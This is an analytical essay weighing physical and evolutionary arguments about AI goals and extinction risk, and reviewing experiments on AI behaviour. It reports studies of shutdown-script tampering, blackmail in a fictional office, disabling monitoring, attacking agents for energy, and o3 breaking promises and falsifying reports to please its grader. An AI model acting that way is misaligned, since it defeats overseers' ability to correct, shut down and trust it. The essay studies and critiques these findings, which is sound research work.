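1. Parts wear out, so the machinery keeps making new ones, and the new parts and the code on them vary.
2. Parts whose side effects help parts like them to be made or kept become more common.
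3. Machines need different conditions from living things.
4. No control system can detect and correct every side effect of its own parts.
5. The uncorrected effects gradually change the environment to suit machines.
6. The changed environment kills people.

In step 1, wear follows from physics, but the variation is an empirical claim about machines that learn and redesign themselves. Steps 2 and 5 are claims about selection, step 3 is chemistry, and step 4 is about the limits of control. Step 6 combines the chemistry with a boundary condition, how much the environment changes.

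Selection can produce this outcome without any part of the system wanting it, because selection preserves effects that nobody planned. In instrumental convergence, by contrast, an agent plans to get resources. Hendrycks makes a similar distinction and calls the evolutionary version "fitness convergence".

The main chemical example in *The convergent dynamic we missed* is the heat needed to melt silicon. But people already make chips this way. The heat stays inside an insulated furnace while staff work nearby, and letting it out would waste energy. The post accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure, and relies instead on innumerable subtler conditions that machines would need but could not monitor. Nobody has listed these conditions, so it is hard to check whether they would harm people.

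The selection steps also have a gap, because selection favours changing the environment only when the benefit goes mainly to the parts that cause the change, as it might inside a single factory. Suppose machines would corrode more slowly in air with less oxygen, and one type of part removes oxygen from the atmosphere. Every machine on Earth benefits equally, including those without the part. In the Price equation, the covariance between having the part and leaving more copies is zero, so selection doesn't spread the part. If removing oxygen takes energy, selection works against the part.

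A lethal change could still happen as a by-product. Mitchell Porter, the commenter who had called displacement plausible but not logically necessary, compared it to the rise of oxygen-breathing life, which is thought to have wiped out most earlier life. Microbes first filled the air with oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis, and they spread because photosynthesis fed them. Descendants of the life that oxygen poisoned still live in mud and in the human gut, but people would have fewer places to survive.

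### What control has to achieve

Ellen argues that control falls further behind as a system grows. Doubling the number of parts from one thousand to two thousand roughly quadruples the pairs that can interact, from 499,500 to nearly two million. Adding monitors doesn't solve this, because they are also parts with side effects of their own.

But a controller doesn't always have to track every interaction. One thermostat can keep a small greenhouse warm, even though its air contains over 10²⁶ molecules. Many changes that would kill people, such as heat, bad air and poisoned water, can also be measured in bulk without tracing each cause. Ellen replies that measuring and correcting take time, during which a small effect can grow into a large one. Ellen adds that correction removes only the variants that are detected, so the undetected ones become more common. These replies are strongest for changes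 that are fast or hard to notice.

Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control, meaning the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and make it meet every safety requirement, is unattainable. Substrate-needs convergence requires a much stronger claim, that incomplete control eventually fails in a way that kills everyone. Incomplete control can be enough to secure a particular outcome, as when a gardener keeps tomatoes alive without being able to predict how any single leaf will grow.

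Ellen and Landry have tried to produce a proof. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* describes a project with Anders Sandberg, who helped develop the idea of sleeping alien civilisations. It acknowledges that nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation, although Landry had set out the reasoning in computer programs and "precise analytical language".

Sandberg's proposed model represents both the AI and its control system as functions that turn strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. A function is "hashy" if it mixes information thoroughly, so that changing one input digit changes the output unpredictably. A thermostat is not hashy, because colder air always leads to more heating. The mathematicians would ask how complex and hashy the AI could become while some control system could still keep its output acceptable.

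To apply such a theorem, someone would have to find out how hashy a real machine economy is in the respects that matter to human survival. Even then, the theorem would cover only step 4. The project leaves for later work the claim that uncontrolled effects converge on human extinction.

### The rates that would settle it

Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives no calculation, but it gives four reasons to expect the extinction to be quick: machines can reuse existing functions, standardised code spreads fast, factories can make new parts in days to months, and conditions on Earth are far from those machines need.

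We can still work out what the estimate would require. Suppose a harmful type of part starts as one in a million parts and has to grow to half of them within 500 years. If the machinery replaces its parts every five years, there are 100 generations, and the harmful type must leave about 15% more copies than its rivals per generation. If it replaces them every month, there are 6,000 generations, and an advantage of 0.23% is enough. Nobody has measured whether any harmful part would have any advantage.

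Correction can stop harmful parts from spreading. If the machinery removes 20% of the harmful parts in each generation, a harmful type with a 15% advantage multiplies by 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, so it shrinks. If one new part in a million turns harmful by accident, the harmful share settles at about 12 in a million. But a harmful type that escapes detection completely keeps its full advantage, so the removal rate that matters is the one for the parts that are hardest to detect.

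We would also need to know how much damage the harmful parts do. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. To remove half of it in 500 years, machines would have to use up oxygen roughly 30 times as fast as burning fossil fuels does today, even if plants stopped replacing it. Releasing a poison might take far less effort, but we can't calculate how much without knowing which poison.

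A similar point comes up in the comments on *What if alignment is not enough*. One commenter expected a superintelligence to find control easier than people do, because building protections takes intelligence. The reply was that this disputes only the size of the control failures, not whether they occur. But the argument requires failures large enough to start a process in which problems accumulate. The hashiness model was not designed to estimate how large the failures would be, and Harris's model of programs that design their successors doesn't estimate this either, since it contains no factories or atmosphere.

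### Could machines restrain themselves?

Porter accepts that the pressure from machines' physical needs is real but doubts that it must outweigh every opposing pressure. An AI could have an instinct against pollution, much as a toddler learns to use a toilet. A machine civilisation could have a culture of leaving people alone, just as most Hindus in India don't eat cows, although they could. Porter adds that engineers could install many safeguards, so that disaster would happen only if all of them failed at once.

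Ellen replies that the cow comparison is misleading because cows and people share a mammal ancestor and need nearly the same conditions, cows are useful to people, and 4,000 years of Hinduism is short on an evolutionary timescale. Ellen adds that redundant safeguards work for aircraft software because its job stays much the same, whereas learning machinery would keep changing what its parts do. Restraint would also have to be nearly universal, because any machines without it would keep expanding.

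Suppose 1% of the machines lack restraint and multiply 1% faster each year than the rest. They become half the population in about 460 years. This supports Ellen's reply if the restrained machines do nothing about the others. If they remove 2% of the unrestrained ones each year, the unrestrained share falls more than a hundredfold over the same period. Laws in human societies can likewise hold even though some people break them. Ellen would say that selection also changes the machines doing the policing, which is possible, but then we need to know how quickly.

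Under *The convergent dynamic we missed*, another commenter suggested that an AI which cared about people could notice the danger and avoid it, perhaps by putting most of its factories on other planets or moving to biological hardware. Ellen replied that an AI made of something like living cells would no longer be artificial, so the theory would not apply to it. This reply relies on a definition of "artificial", but whether people would survive such a move does not depend on what the AI is called.

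When Porter asked what makes the problem unsolvable for every possible mind, Ellen said that critics must first show that the selection pressures are simple enough to model and correct. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims that disaster is necessary. Porter's examples don't show that restraint would last, but they do show that physical incompatibility alone doesn't determine the outcome.

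### Mortal computation

The opposite argument is that today's machines have too little in common with living things to have goals of their own. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) bases this argument on mortal computation, in which software is lost when its hardware fails. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced mortal computation as a way to save energy.

Suppose a gardener trains two greenhouse controllers. One is a digital program, which will run identically on any suitable chip. The other is an analogue circuit whose components all differ slightly from their specifications, and training has adjusted it to their flaws. If the gardener copies the trained circuit's settings to another circuit, the greenhouse overheats, because the learned settings work only in the original.

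Kiefer argues that in a living brain, random physical fluctuations are part of the thinking, and changes in the cells are themselves changes in belief and desire. This is a stronger claim than that such knowledge is hard to copy. A digital chip is built to cancel those fluctuations so that a stray voltage doesn't turn a 0 into a 1. Kiefer compares the digital case to a sign made of flaming letters. The flames carry the message, but any other light would work as well, and the fire could burn just as well in another shape.

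On this view, the source of motivation is the general tendency of entropy to increase, which a living body channels through its structure. Kiefer cites several mathematical accounts of motivation that combine variety with constraint. One of them, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions A tell us about the state S that follows:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H is the entropy of information theory. Suppose a robot has four buttons, each of which takes it to a different corner of the greenhouse. If it presses them equally often, H(S) is 2 bits. Once we know which button it pressed, no uncertainty remains, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that it ends up in a random corner whatever it presses, its empowerment is zero.

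A digital program can calculate this quantity and choose actions to increase it. Kiefer accepts that such programs explore and seem to pursue goals in virtual environments. The mathematics therefore doesn't separate living agents from digital ones, so Kiefer needs the bridging premise that motivation is real only if the entropy belongs to the hardware itself.

### The prediction about reward hacking

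Kiefer predicts from this premise that simulated agents will be prone to reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns rewards when it sees no mess might switch off its camera. People can also seek pleasure at the expense of everything else, as in drug addiction, but they can change their habits and even some of their innate fears. A purely reward-driven agent has no reason to do anything except raise its reward, and Kiefer expects reward hacking to get worse as such agents understand themselves and the world better.

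Reward hacking does occur, but a simpler explanation is that the reward measures something slightly different from what the designers want. If so, reward hacking should occur on any hardware. To compare the two explanations, researchers could train a digital controller and an analogue one with the same flawed reward, such as the reading of a single greenhouse thermometer. If both learned to warm the thermometer instead of the greenhouse, the difference in hardware would not explain the behaviour.

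The premise does not make AI safe, and Kiefer doesn't claim that it does. Kiefer thinks the most serious immediate danger is that people might trust a system that only appears to have stable values, and then find that it behaves differently in new circumstances. Giving machines real motivation would not be enough to remove this danger. Kiefer describes even plankton as "deeply aligned" with human beings, and a machine could likewise have values without having good ones.

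### Metabolism and the functionalist reply

Jaeger's argument from metabolism reaches a similar conclusion, but it depends on who makes the parts and sets the goals, whereas Kiefer's depends on whether physical noise shapes the agent's decisions.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related position, biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. But he treats consciousness and intelligence as separate. Even if only living things can feel, a machine might still pursue a goal very capably.

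Functionalists reject the link between life and goals. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by its material. Suppose a robot's job is to water tomatoes. When someone locks the door, it tries the window, and when the hose breaks, it fetches a bucket. The easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that its goal is to water the tomatoes. Whether it makes its own parts has no bearing on that prediction.

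Jaeger could reply that the goal still belongs to whoever built the robot. A functionalist would answer that people didn't choose their hunger either. The robot can still pour the water wherever its goal came from, though the goal's origin may matter when we decide whom to blame for a flood.

Kiefer's version has a more serious problem. Kiefer relays a suggestion that replacing software-generated random numbers with ones from physical noise would be a first step towards mortal computation, but adds that in living things such noise pervades the whole system. If engineers made that replacement in the watering robot, and the software's random numbers had been good, nobody watching the robot could tell the difference. A change in motivation that doesn't affect behaviour may matter to philosophers, and perhaps to the robot, but it doesn't help us predict what AI will do.

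However, if Kiefer is right that simulated goals do not persist in unfamiliar situations, that would make a difference. Researchers can test this claim by putting a model in such situations and seeing whether it keeps pursuing the same goal.

### Making harm cost energy

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes to use energy limits to make AI safe. The paper calls for an "OMEGA Shift" from training models towards a goal to letting small programs evolve in an artificial environment. Each program has an energy budget E, which changes at every step:

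E(next) = E + αCV − βK − γ.

V is the amount of data the program processes, K is the computing it uses, and γ is a fixed charge for existing. The researcher sets α, β and γ. C rewards accurate prediction by a small network:

C = (size of the incoming data ÷ number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error).

A program disappears when its energy reaches zero, and one with a large surplus can make a mutated copy of itself. Suppose a program starts with 10 units of energy, uses 5 active nodes on data of size 20, and spends a total of 2 units per step, with αV equal to 1. If its prediction error is 0.1, it gains about 1.6 units per step and doubles its energy in seven steps. If the error is 3, it loses 1.8 units per step and disappears in six steps.

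Zare argues that this arrangement prevents reward hacking, because there is no human judge to fool and no human goal that the score might measure badly. The aim is to create conditions in which "harmful behavior is energetically unsustainable". But the equation has no term for harm, so a program that predicts its data well gains energy whether it helps or harms people. The designer could make harmful actions use up energy, but would need a way to measure harm, and programs could evolve to score well on that measure while still causing harm.

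A program could cheat by shrinking its network to almost nothing or memorising a short repeating pattern, so Zare adds rules meant to remove the advantage of doing either. These rules are needed because the equation rewards something other than the complex thinking Zare hopes for. Zare acknowledges that evolution might produce only simple survival tricks, that the framework doesn't guarantee safety and that the experiments have not yet been done.

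The "energy" is also a number in a program, not a quantity of joules. Zare says that the researcher designs this artificial physics, so thermodynamics doesn't support it. The paper describes the system as a digital form of mortal computation, on the grounds that each program's history makes it unique. But a computer can copy every number in such a program. Kiefer's argument also excludes the system, because the chip it runs on still suppresses physical noise.

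Ellen and Hendrycks instead fear programs that vary, copy themselves and compete. Zare cites the parasites that evolved in Tierra as evidence of evolution's creative power, but the parasites also show that limited resources can favor programs that exploit others.

### Where the arguments disagree

| View | Conclusion | Bridging premise |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate-needs convergence | Self-sufficient machines will make the Earth lethal to people. | What the parts need will override whatever the whole system is trying to do. |
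| Jaeger | The present kind of AI will never set its own goals. | Only something that makes itself can have goals of its own. |
| Kiefer | Digital AI can't truly value anything. | Motivation requires physical noise that shapes decisions. |
| Functionalism | AI can have goals on any suitable hardware. | Whatever does the work of a goal is a goal. |
| Zare | The right energy rules could make evolved AI safe. | Harmful behaviour can be made to cost more energy than it brings in. |

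Substrate-needs convergence could be true even if Jaeger and Kiefer are right, because it doesn't require machines to have goals, and machines without goals could still poison the air. Kiefer says that the rise of AI incapable of valuing or feeling anything would be "an unmitigated disaster for life".

The premises can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. An economy of robots that built its own power stations and chip factories would use energy to make the parts that let it take in more. That is close to Jaeger's account of metabolism, so the economy might count as having goals of its own. If its chips were digital, Kiefer would still say that it had none. Jaeger and Kiefer could agree on every physical fact about the robots and still disagree about whether the economy has goals, because physics doesn't specify which of those facts make something a goal.

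## Experiments on what AI models pursue

People may never agree on what makes something a goal, but they can still watch what a trained model does when its energy runs low or when somebody tries to switch it off. Some of the physical arguments predict what they should see:

| Argument | What a trained model should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal requires energy | Gather more resources than its task needs, and avoid shutdown | Capable models that stop gathering or let people switch them off |
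| Fadli's "Second Law of Intelligence" | Drift towards more varied goals unless people keep correcting it | Behaviour that stays steady or becomes more uniform without correction |
| Kiefer's argument about digital hardware | Lose its apparent aims in unfamiliar situations, and exploit flaws in its reward | The same aim persisting in new situations |

Other arguments predict less. If a model resisted shutdown, Jaeger could say it was only pursuing a target that people had set. Substrate-needs convergence is about factories that maintain themselves, so a test on a single model can't confirm or refute it. Natural selection favours whatever gets copied, which depends on who does the copying and why.

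### Agents that need energy to survive

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. They based the experiment on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents with simple rules compete for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stand still and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 units when it lands on an energy source, and it dies when its energy runs out.

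At each step the model receives a description of the nearby squares, writes down its thoughts and picks an action. It can also message its neighbours, give them energy, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt explains all of this but never tells the model to survive. The energy is only a number in a program, so the study tests how models respond to a description of scarcity rather than testing thermodynamics.

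When energy was plentiful, the agents foraged well. A lone agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, agents reproduced without being told to, mostly soon after they had enough energy. But the prompt listed reproduction among the available actions, and the agents had no other task.

A longer experiment, with up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps, is more relevant to the claim that agents will keep gathering resources. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Both had the same rules and energy supply, so the difference came from the models.

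Masumori and Ikegami then made energy scarce by placing two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could roughly double that. In half the trials, they added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

In another experiment, they told a single agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon. The results for all eight models were:

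| Model | Attacked (%) | Attacked in "game" (%) | Shared (%) | Shared in "game" (%) | Followed task, safe path (%) | Followed task, poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
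| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83.3 |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but the percentages and the variation in how often agents shared are what six trials per condition would produce. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five trials out of six, and in one out of six when the prompt mentioned a game. If the extra sentence had no effect, chance alone would still produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. (For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text describes the effect of the sentence the other way round from its table.)

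Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when told it was playing a game. But people playing survival games usually try to stay alive too, and an instinct that one sentence can mostly remove doesn't seem very deep. They did rule out the simpler explanation that the word "kill" in the prompt had encouraged attacks, since milder wordings gave similar results.

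They also conclude that every model showed some kind of survival-oriented behaviour, but they count attacking as preserving oneself, sharing as preserving others and reproducing as preserving one's offspring. Categories that broad would cover almost anything an agent did. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, which shortened its own life, and three of the models neither attacked nor shared under the standard prompt.

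The treasure experiment gives the clearest evidence of agents abandoning a task to avoid death. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in every trial on the safe path but in only a third of the trials with poison. GPT-4o-mini's decline is much weaker evidence, because that model failed half the trials even on the safe path.

However, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as larger models with stronger goal-directed behaviour. If more capable agents better recognise that they must stay alive to achieve their goals, we might have expected these models to be the ones that turned back.

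The experiment also doesn't show whether the agents that turned back cared about surviving or only about the treasure. Models that entered the poison got about half as far north as they did on the safe path, so many may have died before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way had no reason to go on, even if it cared only about the treasure. A better test would let the agent collect the treasure first and die afterwards, so that it had to choose between completing the task and surviving.

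Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training data. People write a great deal about staying alive, and models that learn to predict this writing may learn to reason in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what people have written rather than on physics. A model trained on different text could need just as much electricity and behave differently.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

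Other researchers have tested whether models let people switch them off. Chin reviews several of these experiments, including one by Palisade Research in 2025. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models followed the shutdown procedure almost every time.

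In October 2025, Palisade made the instructions clearer and told the models that shutdown took priority over everything else. Most models resisted less often, though many still resisted sometimes. xAI's Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown in about 90% of runs. That December, Palisade also tested a robot and found some resistance, even when the instructions allowed the shutdown.

All these models use electricity, and all would stop working on the problems if somebody switched them off. Yet their rates of resistance ranged from almost zero to about 90%. Because they all need energy, that need can't explain the range, though differences in training and wording can.

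Researchers disagree about why some models resist. The models might be trying to survive, trying to finish the task, or continuing a familiar kind of story in which an AI fights to survive.

The drop from 79 runs to 7 fits the idea that o3 was pursuing the task it had been given. When the instructions didn't mention shutdown, o3 had been told to solve problems and could treat the script as an obstacle. One added sentence would be less likely to stop a model that was pursuing its own survival. An earlier experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, also fits this idea. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests when Apollo gave it a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1% without that wording.

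But Palisade also found that models resisted more when told they would never run again. This warning doesn't change whether they can finish the current problems, so a wish to finish the task doesn't explain the added resistance. A wish to survive would explain it, and so would the story interpretation, since a fictional AI is most likely to resist when its end is permanent.

A study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives some support to the story interpretation. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office, where each model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. Because the training combined both, we can't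 tell how much the stories contributed. Newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail anyone in the original test.

Claude was more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This is evidence against the simplest version of the interpretation above, in which a model blackmails people because it recognises that the scene is fiction.

Chin concludes that these results come from the pursuit of goals and that none of them demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's. This fits most of the evidence, though not the effect of telling models they will never run again. Chin also suggests that if training stops a model from blackmailing people, the same motive will appear in another form. Chin's evidence is other misbehaviour that Anthropic found, including a model that helped a user commit fraud. Helping with fraud is a serious problem, but it has no obvious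 connection to a model protecting its own goals.

Two changes to the experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers could announce the shutdown after the model had solved every problem. A goal of finishing the problems would then give the model no reason to resist, but a goal of surviving still would. Researchers could also compare a dramatic announcement with a technical one that gave the same facts. If only the dramatic version produced resistance, that would support the story interpretation.

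The rates come from situations that researchers designed to provoke resistance, often by removing harmless alternatives. Anthropic had not seen this kind of blackmail in ordinary use. A rate of 79% in such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often o3 would resist shutdown in an office.

### Learning to please the grader

Palisade's researchers suspect that reinforcement learning is part of the cause. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer to a maths problem, the model may learn to get around any obstacle to reaching that answer.

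A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy the grader and a model trying to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used single and double quotation marks.

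The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and choose whatever made it look good. They had to include the users' preference because, in their first experiments, a model that learned only that one authority liked a style often assumed that the others liked it too.

To compare the copies, they used log-odds. If a model uses a style at a rate R, the log-odds are ln[R/(1 − R)], and the measure of reward-seeking is

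gap = log-odds(R when the grader wants the style and users don't) − log-odds(R when users want it and the grader doesn't).

If the rates are 90% and 50%, for example, the gap is 2.2 − 0 = 2.2. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

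They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. For each version, they trained 36 copies to cover every combination of three coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three, while preferences between the other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

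A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while another copy learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader wanted the task done (%) | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty (%) |
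|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late version had already broken its promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

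These results are a problem for developers because honest behaviour that depends on a grader may disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading. They also bear on two of the physical arguments. Kiefer expects digital agents to exploit their rewards more as they understand themselves better, and later versions of o3 did become more reward-seeking. But the early and late versions both ran on digital chips, so the hardware can't explain the difference. Fadli's law predicts only that goals will become more varied, whereas o3 changed in one direction, towards satisfying the grader.

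The study covers intermediate versions of an OpenAI model, mostly on programming tasks, and the company normally gives models safety training before releasing them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so both results may be right, but reward-seeking doesn't seem to follow automatically from this kind of reinforcement learning.

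Models that think about their graders also make other experiments harder to interpret. Researchers at OpenAI found that, late in a training run of this kind, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about the purpose of a test that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were being tested. A model could also recognise a safety test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewarded. For instance, it might obey a dangerous instruction because it thought obedience would score highest, and an observer could mistake that for a wish to cause harm.

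### How traits spread during training

Højmark and colleagues think that reinforcement learning caused the change in o3, and other researchers have tried to describe mathematically how it could. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population and each training step as a new generation. They arrive at the Price equation for natural selection:

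ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T is the average of s over the model's answers. The factor ω is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The second term accounts for changes in an answer's score. It is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because a sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

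Suppose a fifth of a model's answers to gardeners contain a compliment, and the reward depends only on whether the advice is correct. If answers with compliments happen to be correct more often, a training step might make each of them 10% more likely. The other answers then become 2.5% less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share of answers with compliments rises from 20% to 22%, although the reward doesn't depend on compliments. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

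They tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, as it learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's hint, and they varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model wrong hints and recorded how far its answers moved towards them. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes.

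This test is weaker than it sounds because the Price equation is true of any population. The researchers found ω by scoring the same answers with the model before and after each training step, so they were explaining a change that had already happened. The close match mainly shows that they sampled enough answers. Predicting which traits will spread also requires a theory of what determines ω.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to fill this gap. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety group Redwood Research. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and report that experiments on language models support it. They also use it to predict that, with the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours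 strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

A made-up example shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training steps, and in every environment it can succeed either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards (reward-seeking). At first, each local trick has 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. Each step adds 1% to the weight of reward-seeking and to the weight of the local trick for that step's environment. Only the gain in reward-seeking carries over to other environments.

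If there is only one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, and the local trick keeps 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. If there are ten environments with 100 steps each, each local trick grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7, while reward-seeking grows by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Reward-seeking then has about 77 times the weight of each local trick.

The example assumes that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and that local tricks don't transfer at all. Real strategies transfer to some extent between these extremes. Skill at arithmetic also helps with many tasks, so varied training should favour general skills as well as reward-seeking.

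An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was rare at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separated the cases where reward-seeking became dominant from those where it did not. This shows that the mechanism can work in principle, but the result depends on the assumptions the designer built into the model.

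The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because they compare earlier and later versions from one training run, and the later versions had received more training. To test it directly, researchers could train several copies of one model with equal amounts of computing, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure reward-seeking with Højmark and colleagues' method. If the copies trained on many kinds of task were no more reward-seeking than the others, the prediction would have failed.

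The thermodynamic argument for expansion cannot be tested in a comparable way, because nobody can calculate the reversal probability R for a civilisation. In the training experiment, researchers would choose the number of environments and could count how often each copy sided with the grader. The experiment's prediction is also much narrower, since it covers which strategies become common during one kind of training, not whether AI will leave the Earth or displace people.

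Even this narrow prediction needs facts about the particular model. Soubki and colleagues point out that in their simulations, a trait can't spread if none of the model's answers show it, however well it would score. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic, the result of reinforcement learning also depends on the strategies an AI model starts with, because those that begin ahead tend to pull further ahead. These starting strategies are a boundary condition, and researchers can estimate how common each one is by sampling the model's answers before reinforcement learning.

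## Observations of deployed systems and the AI industry

AI now uses enough electricity to show up in world statistics, so some of the physical arguments can also be checked outside the laboratory. If systems that dissipate more energy tend to prevail, the AI industry should turn more and more energy into heat. If selection shapes AI, its effects should be visible in which models people copy and keep. If every goal requires resources, AI agents doing real work should sometimes take resources that nobody gave them.

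### Rising totals and falling energy per task

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The report projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026 the agency was projecting about 1,000 terawatt-hours for that year, according to Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

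The energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives the example of Google, which estimated that its median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours and reported a 33-fold fall in the year to May 2025.

Together these trends imply a large increase in use. If all the electricity in AI data centres had gone to tasks that became ten times more efficient, 50% more electricity would have been enough for 15 times as much work. The real increase is harder to estimate, because the same data centres also train models and people have moved on to tasks that use more energy. Making a video or running an agent through a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

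Text alone can't account for the growth. Ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year even at 1 watt-hour each. The IEA notes that companies haven't published how they will divide their new capacity between training, video, agents and other uses. Agents could matter most in the long run. They can work when nobody is waiting for an answer, so human attention limits demand less than it used to.

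Efficiency can increase total consumption because people find more uses for something that has become cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If a gardener buys lamps that need half as much electricity, total consumption falls by a quarter when the gardener lights one and a half times as many trays, but rises by half when the gardener lights three times as many. AI has been closer to the second case, with use growing faster than efficiency and total electricity consumption rising.

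Ordinary demand for a cheaper service predicts that total energy use will rise. So does the principle of maximum entropy production, which holds that driven systems settle into the state that dissipates energy fastest. A rise in the total is therefore not evidence for either explanation over the other.

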